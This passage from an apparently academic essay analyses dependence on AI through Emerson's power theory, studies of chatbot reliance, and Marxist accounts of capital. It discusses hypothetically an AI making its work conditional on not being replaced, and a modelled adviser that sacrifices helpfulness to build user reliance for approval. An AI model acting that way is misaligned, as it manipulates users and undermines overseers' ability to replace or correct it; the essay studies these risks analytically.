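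The remaining remedy is to have agents check other agents' work, as Sumner did with the reviewers. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, one fault in a hundred gets past both. If they are copies of the same model and always miss the same faults, one in ten still gets through. In practice, reviewers will fall somewhere between these cases. Giving them different information from what the writer had, as Sumner did, probably helps, and using a model from another developer might help more. Either way, the firm has delegated the checking too, and needs a way to find out how well the reviewers do it.

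McCubbins, Noll and Weingast suggested a way to get information that takes less effort in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987). When the law makes an agency announce its plans and hear from the people affected, those people do much of the monitoring. Legislators learn about problems before the agency acts, from people with a strong interest in reporting them. A firm could use the same method by having its purchasing agent give suppliers two weeks' notice and a human to write to. A supplier could then explain that a flood had delayed its delivery, which the agent's records might not show. The pensioner in Spain had no such chance to explain. The method depends on people finding out that a system is about to affect them, and on somebody at the firm having the time and authority to act on what they write.

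## Dependence on AI as a source of power

Suppose a supplier complains that the purchasing agent has treated it unfairly, and the manager agrees. The manager may still leave the agent running if nobody at the firm remembers how to place orders without it. The firm now depends on the agent. One party depends on another to the degree that it needs something the other controls and cannot easily get it elsewhere. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued that power comes from this kind of dependence. His theory helps show who gains when people rely on AI, but it is harder to apply when the thing they rely on cannot bargain.

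### Emerson's equation

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling people powerful without saying over whom. The same person may dominate a neighbour and take orders from an employer, so Emerson treated power as a property of the relation between two parties. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and equated it with B's dependence on A:

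Pab = Dba

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants the things A controls. It falls as B can get them elsewhere with less expense or effort. For example, someone who wants to build a house depends more on a lender if they want the house badly, and less if other lenders would offer a similar loan. Emerson did not specify exactly how the two factors combine.

Dependence is usually mutual, so B also has power over A, equal to A's dependence on B. If A and B have equal power over each other, neither has an advantage, but both still have power. Two people who badly need each other can each get the other to do a great deal.

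Power that comes from dependence shows only when one party demands something the other would rather not give. But an investigator can estimate a lender's power over a builder before any dispute by looking at the builder's other options.

Emerson used an example about children to show how power can change. Two children, A and B, have only each other to play with, and they take turns choosing the game. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, while B needs A as much as before. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, even if none of the children understood why.

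There are four ways to restore the balance. B can want less by losing interest in playing with others. B can find alternatives by making new friends, as builders who face a single lender will welcome another. The weaker parties can form a coalition and deal with the stronger one together, as workers do in a union. Or B can give A status. Emerson thought groups honour the members they would find hardest to keep, because prestige is easy for the group to grant and gives those members a reason to stay.

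He distinguished all four from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party becomes less bothered by the stronger party's demands. This makes the relation more comfortable but does not reduce the stronger party's power.

### Two hospitals

Imagine two hospitals, Riverside and St Anne's, that each send 10,000 X-rays a month to the same diagnostic model and pay its vendor $4 per X-ray. St Anne's keeps a team of radiologists who could take over all the work at $10 per X-ray. Riverside has disbanded its team, and the cheapest outside readers charge $30. Suppose also that all the readers are equally accurate and could start tomorrow.

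| | St Anne's | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Price now, per X-ray | $4 | $4 |
| Next best option, per X-ray | $10 | $30 |
| Largest price rise the hospital would accept, per X-ray | $6 | $26 |
| The same rise, per month | $60,000 | $260,000 |

The hospitals need the readings equally, so the difference comes entirely from their alternatives. The vendor could also use its position to ask for something other than money, such as patients' scans to train its next model.

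St Anne's has to pay to keep its team in practice even while the model does the work. If the vendor always charged as much as it could, keeping the team in practice would be worth up to $200,000 a month to the hospital. If the vendor never raises its price, the team will look like a waste of money. An administrator who needs to cut costs can see the salaries in the budget but not the price rises that the team has prevented, so a hospital may become dependent without anyone deciding that it should.

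The vendor depends on the hospitals too, but perhaps not much on any one of them. Imaging Technology News' *AZ Med X-ray AI Applications Now Available on RapidAI’s Enterprise Platform* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 hospitals use one company's platform for clinical AI. If they all paid the same, losing one would cost the company less than 0.04% of its income from them. How much each hospital needs the company depends on what the hospital could use instead.

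Riverside could try any of Emerson's remedies. It could use the model only at night, sign a contract with a second vendor, or let the vendor use its good name in advertising so that the vendor would want to keep it as a customer. It could also band together with other hospitals. In August 2026, twelve American health systems formed a group with Aidoc, a diagnostic AI company, to improve diagnosis and share what they learn about evidence and governance, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026). Because the vendor is a member, this group is not a coalition in Emerson's sense. It would become one if the twelve health systems negotiated Aidoc's prices together and were prepared to leave together.

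Relying on a system can make the alternatives worse. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's theory to the records that AI systems keep of their dealings with people. In one example, a customer disputes a refused loan, and the company cites old conversations with its assistant. The customer has no comparable record, and would also leave that history behind by moving to a competitor. Dorri and Zwick say the power these records give exists even if nobody abuses it, and they usually attribute it to the company rather than to its software. One remedy they propose is to give both sides equal access to the records, which would also make it easier to leave.

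### Can the reserve team still do the work?

St Anne's has an alternative only if its radiologists can still read X-rays without AI. The best evidence on whether doctors keep such skills is mixed. It comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on live video of the bowel.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues in which 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced AI and the rest in the three months after. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. A change in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall.

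Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They found no significant loss of skill. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used the AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. This is reassuring, but the results are also compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

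Without waiting for better studies, a hospital such as St Anne's could ask its team to read a random sample of X-rays unaided each month and compare the results with earlier ones. It could also switch the model off for a day to see what happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends similar precautions, including independent fallback systems and tested procedures for switching to them. Riverside has no fallback, so its right to switch the model off has little practical use.

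### Does the model have any leverage?

Riverside depends on the model's readings, but this dependence gives leverage to the vendor, not the model. Leverage is power that comes from being able to withhold what another party depends on. Emerson's equation doesn't give the model power over the hospital, because Emerson assumed that each party could grant or deny what the other wanted, and a diagnostic model that scores every X-ray it receives can't deny anything. Similarly, a diabetic's dependence on insulin gives leverage to the manufacturer, which can raise the price.

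Dependence can still add to a system's power without any threat, because it makes the system harder to overrule. Suppose Riverside has an AI agent that, unlike the diagnostic model, chooses which patients to scan first, and replacing it would cost $260,000. That gives the agent some freedom to act, and it has power over any patient whose place in the queue nobody can correct in time, even though it can't make the hospital do anything.

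Chatbots, and agents built on them, can also withhold their work by refusing requests. Suppose one of them writes Riverside's letters to insurers and declines to finish a letter until someone corrects the date of a treatment, and the staff correct it. By Emerson's definition, someone or something has overcome the hospital's resistance, although it may not be the model. If the developer trained the model to require accurate records, the refusal carries out the developer's policy, much as Lazar says of chatbots' refusals in general. The power is more plausibly the model's own if nobody foresaw such a case and nobody could change the model's response before the letter was due.

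In both cases the power is slight as long as a secretary can write the letter instead. It would be considerable if the hospital had no secretaries left and every available model had learned to refuse the same requests, since the effect would then resemble a strike even if nobody had organized the refusals.

Even then, the model would only be withholding the letter, whereas strikers usually stop work to get something else, such as higher pay. To bargain this way, a model would have to make its work conditional, for example by reading X-rays only if the hospital agreed not to replace it. It would need a goal that extends beyond the task, and the hospital would have to be unable to replace or retrain it quickly enough to avoid giving in. A refusal to write one letter is not evidence of either condition.

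### People who rely on chatbots

A hospital can plan for an outage, but some people who rely on a chatbot have little to fall back on. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues recorded reliance of this kind. The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. One model screened out conversations with no bearing on the question, and a stronger one rated the rest for three risks:

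- that the user would form false beliefs;
- that the user would hand moral judgments over to the chatbot;
- that the user would let it decide or script actions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

It also rated four conditions that might make these risks worse, including reliance. In a check against human raters, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of theirs on a four-level scale.

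The study found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with a hundred million daily conversations. Actual harm was harder to detect. About 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs, and 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

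The researchers called reliance severe if the user could not function without the AI. Some users asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Others dismissed therapy or their families as unhelpful, and about a quarter of those with moderate or severe reliance seemed to have no working support from other people. These users had both the strong need and the lack of alternatives that produce dependence in Emerson's theory.

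Conversations in which users relied more on the chatbot also tended to carry more of the three risks. That does not show that reliance causes them, because someone in a crisis may both rely on a chatbot and be easier to mislead. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they usually could not tell what the user did next. They also studied only one company's chatbot. In a sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, the problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But the mix of people who give ratings may have changed over that year, and users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles.

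Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill does not always mean losing power. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where they like, and so keeps their power-to. But this argument leaves out the power of whoever runs the satellites, which is greater if no sailor can navigate without them.

Many users feel that AI has made them more capable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Ten hours before a meeting with investors, a chatbot failed to produce the presentation that one business owner had asked for. She made it herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways, including in leaving a religious cult. A medical student who received a false figure in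 investment advice said, "It isn't supposed to be reliable". This resembles what Emerson called cost reduction, because expecting less makes the errors easier to bear but doesn't make the student less dependent.

The study relied on people's own accounts, so it cannot measure how much more they could actually do. Several participants feared becoming too dependent on AI. People with unstable lives gained the most, such as a woman with several jobs and little contact with family or friends, who used a chatbot as her trainer, nutritionist and adviser. People with the fewest alternatives may therefore gain the most power-to from AI while giving its provider the most power over them.

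### An adviser that can only talk

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks how much control a person could lose to an AI that gives advice and does nothing else. The person is always free to ignore it. In Oberman's mathematical model, a share of the person's behaviour, written ε, follows the advice, and the rest is what they would have done anyway. The share changes from one round of advice to the next:

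next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. In each round the AI can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person rely more on the AI. Its reward is the person's approval, and by assumption, people who already rely on an adviser approve of it more.

Oberman gives an example in which reliance never fades and the AI's reward has no term for dependence. A message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 immediately, then raises it by up to 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting for 5% less than the one before. If the AI sends such a message at the start of a 15-round session, the later gains total about 0.097, which is less than the initial loss, so the AI does better by simply answering. In a 16-round session the gains total about 0.102, so it does better by building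 reliance. If the relationship had no end, the AI would keep building reliance for 64 rounds, until about 47% of the person's behaviour followed its advice.

The disempowerment index measures the resulting loss by the goals the person had at the beginning:

Dis(t) = V_alone(x₀) − E[V(t)]

The first term is what the person could have achieved from their starting situation, x₀, with no AI. The second is what they can expect to achieve from where they are at time t, averaged over the ways things might have gone. The index also breaks down into three parts:

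Dis(t) = L_disp(t) + L_chan(t) − E[Ben(t)]

L_disp is the displacement loss, or how much worse the person's situation has become. L_chan is the channel loss, or the value they can no longer guarantee because some of their behaviour follows the AI's advice. Ben is a credit for how much better the actual advice is than the worst the AI could give.

Suppose someone can spend each day on a hard task they value at 1 or an easy one they value at 0, and would always choose the hard task if left alone. Their circumstances stay the same, so there is no displacement loss. If ε is 0.3, bad advice could reduce what they achieve to an average of 0.7 a day, so the channel loss is 0.3. If the AI recommends the easy task, the credit is 0 and the index is 0.3. If it recommends the hard task, the credit is 0.3 and the index is 0. The person then achieves as much as before, but only because the advice happens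 to be good, just as the pensioner's discount depends on a well-disposed official.

A safety check at launch cannot limit this loss, because ε grows afterwards. Oberman shows that a cap on ε would limit the channel loss if the conversation could not change the cap. Wiping the AI's memory often enough would remove the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure would undo past harm or restore skills the person had lost through disuse.

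The results follow from a deliberately simple model, in which people either obey advice or ignore it and never use it to work out a better plan of their own. The assumption about approval has some support from Sharma and colleagues, who found that users rated the riskier conversations more highly. But they also tested a preference model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. When they used it to pick the best answers to 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed. Real training may therefore reward dependence less than users' ratings would.

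Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, had already simulated people taking recommendations from a truthful AI that put no pressure on them. Small random biases could still grow until they affected what people were able to choose. Neither work depends on the AI seeking power. In Oberman's example, however, a company aware of the result could end every session after 15 rounds, so whoever sets the reward and the length of the memory holds much of the power over the user.

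### What AI and institutions need from people

AI systems also need people to make their chips, keep the electricity running and repair the data centres. A model with no goals does not depend on this work in Emerson's sense, but the company that runs it does. If AI agents came to have goals of their own, the people who do this work would have leverage over them, at least until machines could do it instead. Most people, such as nurses, would not have this leverage directly, because unlike power station staff they could not shut down a data centre.

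Ordinary people have had more leverage over companies and governments because these institutions need their work, spending and taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that payments for labour have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The figures overlap because people spend what they earn. The paper argues that the economy serves human wants largely because it needs people to produce things and buy them. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would spending unless people received money in some other way.

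The 60% figure is only a rough guide to leverage. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny share of national income, but they could ground a country's planes because nobody else can do their job. Emerson similarly wondered whether baseball teams value pitchers for what they contribute or because good ones are hard to find. Workers may also keep earning good wages for some time after their employer could manage without them.

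People can lose the leverage they get from being needed, even if no one acts against them. Suppose a firm's call handlers could once have stopped its business by walking out. The firm buys an AI system to answer calls at night, then finds that the system could handle 80% of calls at any hour. It dismisses no one and has no quarrel with its staff, but a walkout would now leave only a fifth of calls unanswered. Cyrus McCormick bought moulding machines to break a union, whereas this firm weakened its workers' position by accident. A union would not restore the balance unless it also had some say over the AI system.

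Governments could come to need people less in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. A government that lives on oil money has less reason to listen to its citizens because it does not need to tax them, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position.

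The comparison with oil states may understate the danger, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. AI might replace many of them too. But Norway has earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. It had elections, courts and a working tax system before it found the oil. This suggests that people can keep political power after their government comes to need their money less, if strong institutions already exist.

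A government could make up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. This would keep people fed and spending, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also give the state economic leverage over them. Workers can refuse to work if they think their wages are too low, but people who thought the payment was too low would have no work to withhold and would have to rely on their votes.

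## Marx on capital as an alien power, and the comparison with AI

Karl Marx, the nineteenth-century German critic of capitalism, wrote about people who had almost nothing to sell except their work. They could withhold that work, unlike people who live on a government payment. Marx thought that by selling their work, workers built up a power that ruled them. He called this power capital, meaning wealth that its owners use to hire labour and buy materials in order to gain more wealth. A loom that a weaver uses at home as a tool becomes capital when a mill owner hires people to run it for profit. Some later writers have compared capital with AI, because people make both and might lose control of both.

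### Estranged labour

In the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx starts from what he considers an economic fact, that workers become poorer the more wealth they produce. What they make belongs to someone else and confronts them "as a power independent of the producer". He compares this to religion, in which the more people put into God, the less they keep in themselves.

Suppose a weaver's work adds $1,000 a week to the value of a mill's cloth, and the mill pays her $600. After 50 weeks the owner has kept $20,000 and uses it to buy a machine that lets one weaver do the work of two. The weaver's work has paid for a machine that may put her out of a job. In Emerson's terms, the owner now depends on her less, while she still needs the wage as much as before.

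Marx then asks who holds this alien power. He says the gods were never the real masters of labour, even when the Egyptians built temples in their service, and neither was nature. He reasons that if the work is a torment to the worker, it must give pleasure to somebody else, and concludes that "only man himself can be this alien power over man".

This is an early version of the instrument view, but Marx's argument for it is weak. He rules out gods and nature as holders of the power but never considers that nobody might hold it. Workers can lose control of what they make without anyone else gaining control of it. Work can also be miserable without giving anyone pleasure, as might happen at a mill that is losing money.

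### The machine as virtuoso

Marx returned to the subject in 1858, in a passage of his *Grundrisse* notebooks that later readers called *The Fragment on Machines*. A worker with a hand tool supplies the skill, so the result depends on the worker's ability. In a factory, Marx says, the machine has the skill and is "itself the virtuoso". The worker watches it and prevents interruptions. The science that makes the machine work is not in the worker's head, and acts on the worker through the machine "as an alien power".

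A few pages later, however, Marx denies that machinery is capital by nature. It would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money. In his view, machinery makes workers dependent only because they work for wages and the machine is someone's capital. Engels, by contrast, thought that the steam engine would set the hours of work no matter who owned the mill.

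Marx also thought that owners install machines to gain more surplus labour, not to make work easier. Suppose weavers work ten hours a day and take six of them to produce value equal to what their wages buy. The other four hours are surplus labour, which benefits the owner. If machines make food and clothing so cheap that three hours of work cover the same purchases, the owner can get seven hours of surplus labour without lengthening the day or giving the weavers less to eat. *Chapter 15*, a guide to the part of *Capital* about machinery, notes the paradox that machines that reduce the effort needed to make something can lead to more work.

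### How competition compels owners

Marx never put his account of this kind of power into one systematic theory. The Danish philosopher Søren Mau (2021), in *'The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations'*, tries to build one from his writings. The title comes from a passage in *Capital*, where Marx says that violence played the greatest part in creating capitalism but that owners seldom need it afterwards. The process works roughly like this:

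1. Most people do not own land, tools or anything else they could live on, so they have to sell their labour. They can leave any particular employer, but they cannot leave all employers.
2. Whoever buys the labour directs the work and owns the product.
3. Employers have to sell their products in competition with each other, which forces them to keep costs down.
4. They therefore reorganise the work, usually by dividing it into small tasks and bringing in machines. A worker who has learned only one of these tasks cannot easily set up alone.
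5. Workers who lose their jobs compete for the remaining ones, which helps employers to keep wages low. The process then starts again with workers who are more dependent than before.

Mau points out that capital's power is partly a result of its own use. He gives the example of modern supply chains, which make it easier for firms to move production away from rebellious workers. They also mean that workers who took over a factory might have only one small part of what they needed to make anything.

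In the third step, owners come under pressure themselves. Imagine two mills that make cloth for $9 a metre and sell it for $10. One owner buys a machine that cuts the cost to $7, and lowers the price to $8. The second owner would prefer to keep all her weavers, but she now loses a dollar on every metre she sells at that price. Unless she can find customers who will pay more, she has to buy the machine too or eventually close. The first owner may not have wanted the machine either, and may have bought it only for fear that the second owner would. Jacobin's *Under Capitalism, We're All Dominated by the Invisible Threads of the Market* (2023), a review of Mau's book on the subject, notes that competition often works through this kind of anticipation, with firms cutting costs because a rival might, even if none is about to.

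Marx therefore called the capitalist the personification of capital. He meant that capitalists have authority over workers because of what they own, whatever their character, and must pursue profit to remain capitalists. Mau (2023), in *Mute Compulsion [Excerpt]*, adds that capitalists can still manage in very different ways. Google has offered its employees free mindfulness classes, while Walmart has forbidden casual remarks on duty as "time theft". Mau regards these as different means to the same end.

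### Do capitalists hold the power?

On one reading of Marx, capital's power is the power of capitalists as a class. Marx says so almost directly in the 1844 manuscripts. In a later passage that Mau quotes, he describes competing capitalists as "hostile brothers" who divide up the loot of other people's labour, so they benefit together despite their rivalry. *Capital* also supports this reading. Pasquinelli observes in *Vectors for Workers* that its discussion of machinery ends with workers resisting the machines. Cyrus McCormick's moulding machines fit this reading well, since he accepted worse castings and higher running costs to destroy a union.

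The philosophical argument for the class reading is that owners have more choice than they admit. A mill owner cannot refuse the machine alone, but all the owners could support a law that limited hours or protected jobs in every mill, which would prevent them from undercutting each other, at least within one country. Marx complained that defenders of the factory system protested at the slightest sign of state intervention. Owners who oppose such a law are constrained by competition, but they also help to keep that constraint in place.

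The other reading is that capital dominates everyone, including capitalists. Its best-known defender is the historian Moishe Postone, whose *Time, Labor and Social Domination* appeared in 1993. Nesbitt writes in *From the Moving Contradiction to the Automatic Subject* that the book broke definitively with class-based readings of *Capital*. Postone argued that class and property cannot fully explain domination under capitalism. Winn explains in *Postone on power, structure and agency* that, for Postone, the need to produce value imposes a particular use of time on rich and poor alike. For example, if most weavers take an hour to make a metre of cloth, a weaver who takes two hours will get no more for it, and so is under pressure to work faster even if nobody orders it.

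The texts also support this reading well. In *Capital* (1867), Marx says that the values of products change independently of what their producers want, foresee or do. The producers' own social action seems to them to be the action of objects "which rule the producers instead of being ruled by them". The producers here are everyone who makes things for sale, and Marx has not yet divided them into capitalists and workers. Later in the chapter he describes a society in which production has mastery over people.

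Critics think Postone gives human action too small a role. *Moishe Postone's Time, labour and social domination*, a hostile review, objects that Postone reduces class struggle to a minor part of a nearly mechanical process.

Mau tries to account for both kinds of domination. He argues that the market can dominate everyone only where one class controls what the rest need to live. But the existence of that class does not explain why its members must compete, so neither kind of domination reduces to the other. He disagrees with the sociologist Vivek Chibber, who sees a boss's authority as personal power, much like a feudal lord's, on top of the pressure of the market. Mau replies that a worker has to obey a boss but can change bosses, while a serf had to obey a particular lord.

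That reply shows that the worker's dependence is impersonal, but not that the boss has no power. If competition forces the mill owner to dismiss ten of her twenty weavers to stay in business, she still chooses which ten. Each weaver is therefore right to think that the owner has power over her, even though the owner could not keep everyone. An owner with few rivals and large profits would have less excuse, because she could afford to keep more weavers.

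### Fetishism

Marx's account of how people misunderstand this process is probably his best argument for the instrument view. He called the misunderstanding fetishism, after the worship of objects that people have made. A table is an ordinary piece of wood until someone makes it for sale. Then it seems to have a value of its own, which rises and falls as if by nature. Examining the wood would not reveal this value, because it comes from how people who work separately compare and exchange what they make. A relation between people therefore looks like a relation between things.

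Marx describes other ways of organising work to show that this appearance is not inevitable. A medieval serf who worked on his lord's land knew whom he was working for. The bread and clothes that a peasant family made for itself did not seem to have any power over the family. On this view, people who speak of the market punishing a country or rewarding a firm overlook the people who are buying and selling.

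It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. When a firm says AI has eliminated 200 jobs, a manager has usually decided to dismiss 200 people. Kirk argues in *The Fetish of Autonomy* that calling AI an autonomous force is ideological because it conceals the human labour these systems depend on. BOSCO is an even clearer example, because the pensioner might have got her discount with the same code if the electricity companies had treated its output as a suggestion.

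This suggests that talk of powerful AI is fetishism when the AI's effect would disappear if people treated the system differently while the system itself stayed the same. Money's power would disappear in this way, since a banknote that nobody accepts is a piece of paper, but a chatbot's ability to win an argument does not depend on an agreement to treat its words as persuasive. Much of what an AI system does is more like Marx's example of light passing from an object to the eye, a real physical relation that he contrasts with the value of a commodity.

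Marx also did not think that understanding the fetish was enough to end it. He compares it to air, which stayed the same after chemists discovered which gases it contains. A mill owner who has read *Capital* still has to match her rival's price. Marx thought that people would regain control only when they organised production together according to a plan. His account of fetishism is therefore a reason to look for the people behind a powerful thing, but those people may not be able to control it. The argument that AI's power is human power because AI is a tool likewise does not show that people can control AI.

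### The argument of *Inhuman Power*

The fullest comparison of capital with AI is Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff's *Inhuman Power*, published in 2019. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, goes through it chapter by chapter. The book agrees that employers use talk of automation to intimidate workers, but it criticises writers who conclude that AI is mostly hidden human labour. It expects AI to become part of the economy's infrastructure, as railways and electricity did. Its argument is roughly this:

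1. Under capitalism, what people produce comes to rule them.
2. Competition makes firms replace workers with machines whenever this is cheaper.
3. AI may eventually do nearly all the work that people do.
4. So capital could go on growing without human workers, who would have lost their means of resisting it.

In DigiLabour's interview *Dyer-Witheford*, Nick Dyer-Witheford warned people on the left who hope AI will free humans from capital that it might instead free capital from humans.

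The meaning of the conclusion depends on how one reads the first premise. If capital's power belongs to capitalists, capital without workers would leave the owners in charge of everyone else. If capital dominates its owners too, they might be no more able than anyone else to change direction. Dyer-Witheford says a few very large companies control the development of AI. That favours the first reading, because companies with few rivals usually have more freedom to choose, although these companies are also competing with each other.

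The second premise is the most secure. The third was speculative in 2019, when the book's examples included AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It is much less speculative now that one engineer can supervise the conversion of half a million lines of code in 11 days. But AI's ability to write software does not yet show that machines could do all the work of nurses or electricians.

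Marxists have their own objection to drawing this conclusion from these premises. Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* defends Marx's claim that only labour creates value, on the grounds that humans have causal powers that machines lack. If only labour creates value, an economy without workers would produce no surplus value, and capital could not grow. A reply, Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), says that Marx never based value on special human creativity. Marx did expect a problem of this kind. According to *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, he thought that firms adopt labour-saving technology to get ahead of their competitors even though their profits depend on labour. In the *Fragment* he concludes that capital is working towards its own dissolution.

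I don't think this dispute matters much to the question of power. Even if Marx was right that a fully automated farm produces no value in his sense, the farm still produces food, and whoever or whatever controls it can withhold that food.

### Where capital and AI differ

Khreiche notes that the book also draws on Nick Land's controversial 2014 essay "The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence". Capital does not choose anything, which is a problem for the claim that the two are identical. When the price of coal rises, thousands of firms decide separately what to do, and the economy shifts as a result. Nothing in this process compares the options for the economy as a whole, though the shift may look like a clever response to the price. Mau treats capital as a property that emerges from relations among people, not as a being that acts.

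The purchasing agent compares options, at least for its own firm, and could have kept the supplier it dropped. It therefore more plausibly meets the second condition of Lazar's test, the ability to do otherwise, than capital does. An AI system with suitable goals could also do things that capital never could, such as notice that workers were planning a strike and prepare for it. Capitalists have often done this, but then the power is theirs, not capital's. On the other hand, people can switch off a particular AI system, which they cannot do with competition.

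Capital and AI also differ in how much they need people. Capital has always needed workers, which has limited what owners could do to them. If AI could replace nearly all workers, this limit would mostly disappear, although owners might still live on their income from capital.

Under Mau's definition of class, domination need not end when the exploitation of labour does. He defines class by people's access to what they need to live, and counts the unemployed and unpaid carers as well as wage-workers among those whom capital dominates. People with no jobs and no property would therefore be as dominated as before, and they would have lost their best means of fighting back. This supports *Inhuman Power* more strongly than any general resemblance between machines and capital does.

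AI systems are part of somebody's capital, which makes the comparison a little misleading. It may be more useful to ask how competition affects people's control of AI. Suppose a firm makes a profit of 1% on its sales, and paying managers to review its AI purchasing agent's orders would take 2% of sales. If its rivals do without the reviews, the firm will have to do the same or raise its prices and risk losing customers, though the owner may know that small suppliers will suffer without them. Every firm in the industry could end up giving its agent power over suppliers, even if every owner would have preferred to have the reviews.

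Here the impersonal pressure Marx described helps an AI system become a holder of power by raising the cost of overruling the system. Dyer-Witheford hopes for public deliberation about when to adopt AI, instead of submission to what he calls "competitive automatism". He personally favours slower growth and more equal wealth. Requiring every firm to review such orders would be a smaller step in the same direction, but it would work only if firms in other countries could not undercut those that complied.

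### Domination without an agent

The mill owner who has to buy the machine is under real compulsion, but it is hard to say that anyone has power over her. Dahl's measure, M, gives an odd answer. If there are only two mills, the rival's purchase makes a large difference to what she does, so he has power over her, whether or not he has ever thought about her. If there are a thousand, no single rival makes any noticeable difference, so M is close to zero for each of them, even though she is under at least as much pressure as she was with one rival.

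Mau would say that capital has the power. His article defines power as an ability to make people do certain things, and capital certainly makes people do things. But the holder of an ability can normally choose whether to use it, so having this effect isn't enough to show that capital has an ability. Jacobin's reviewer complains that Mau's book never separates having power from exercising it, which matters here because competition has no such choice. The reviewer also objects that Mau conflates power with domination. A government can have power over people and use it in their interests, and a socialist government would need to do so.

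Lukes would call the owner's situation structure, and Hayward would call it power. If domination means subjection to illegitimate power-over, as Bales defines it, then nothing dominates her in Lukes's sense of "power". That seems to dismiss what Marx described too quickly, since people can lose control of their lives to something they made together, and it may be harder to escape than any tyrant. "Compulsion", the word Marx uses in his phrase about economic relations, describes this better than "power" does, because things that make no decisions, such as hunger and bad weather, can still compel people to act.

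The distinction matters in practice for the supplier that lost its orders. If the purchasing agent had power over the supplier, the firm could reduce that power by restoring the reviews. But the firm may have dropped them because of competition, and the supplier cannot relieve that pressure by complaining to any one firm or changing its mind. That would take a change in the rules for the whole industry.

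## Whether one party's loss of power must be another's gain

If competition forces every firm in an industry to stop reviewing its purchasing agent's orders, every owner loses some power over which suppliers survive. Someone else does not necessarily gain that power, because the total amount of power, unlike the amount of farmland in a region, can shrink.

Political theorists call power constant-sum, or zero-sum, if one party's loss must be another's gain. On a variable-sum conception, the total amount of power can grow or shrink, so everyone might gain or lose power at once.

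The constant-sum view of power is very old. Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, cites Benedict Anderson's finding that ancient Javanese culture took the universe to contain a fixed quantity of power, so that more in one place meant less elsewhere. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes came close to this view when he wrote that opposed powers cancel out, and that power is the excess of one person's over another's. Suppose two rival armies have 50,000 and 30,000 soldiers. If each recruits 40,000 more, both can do more damage, but the larger army's excess is still 20,000. If power is this excess, neither army can gain any unless the other loses some.

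In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined power as a person's present means of obtaining some future good. If two farmers each dig a well, both gain power in this sense, and neither takes it from the other.

### Power as a kind of credit

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small and irresponsible class was coming to hold most of the real power in the United States. A year later, the sociologist Talcott Parsons replied that Mills had a "zero-sum" concept of power because he saw it only as a means for one group to get what it wants by preventing another from getting what it wants. Parsons agreed that people compete for power as they do for wealth, but he thought that someone has to produce power, like wealth, before anyone can divide it.

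This may oversimplify Mills. In a later passage, which *Individuality and Society* quotes, Mills wrote that "history is fate" in societies where the means of power are decentralised. Countless people change such a society through small actions, and nobody steers it. Mills thought modern elites can steer theirs to some extent. If so, they have some power that they did not take from anyone, because nobody had it before.

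Parsons developed the comparison with wealth in 1963. He described power as a medium, like money, that a government uses to get people to meet binding obligations. People accept the obligations because they serve collective goals, and the government can punish those who refuse.

Such a medium can expand, as money does when banks lend. Suppose people deposit $1,000 in a bank, which lends $900 to a builder. The depositors still have $1,000 to spend and the builder has $900, so there is more money to spend than before. This works as long as the depositors don't all want their money back at once. Similarly, a government that people trust can take on more than it could achieve by punishing them one by one. Parsons's example was the New Deal, the expansion of the American government's role in the economy in the 1930s.

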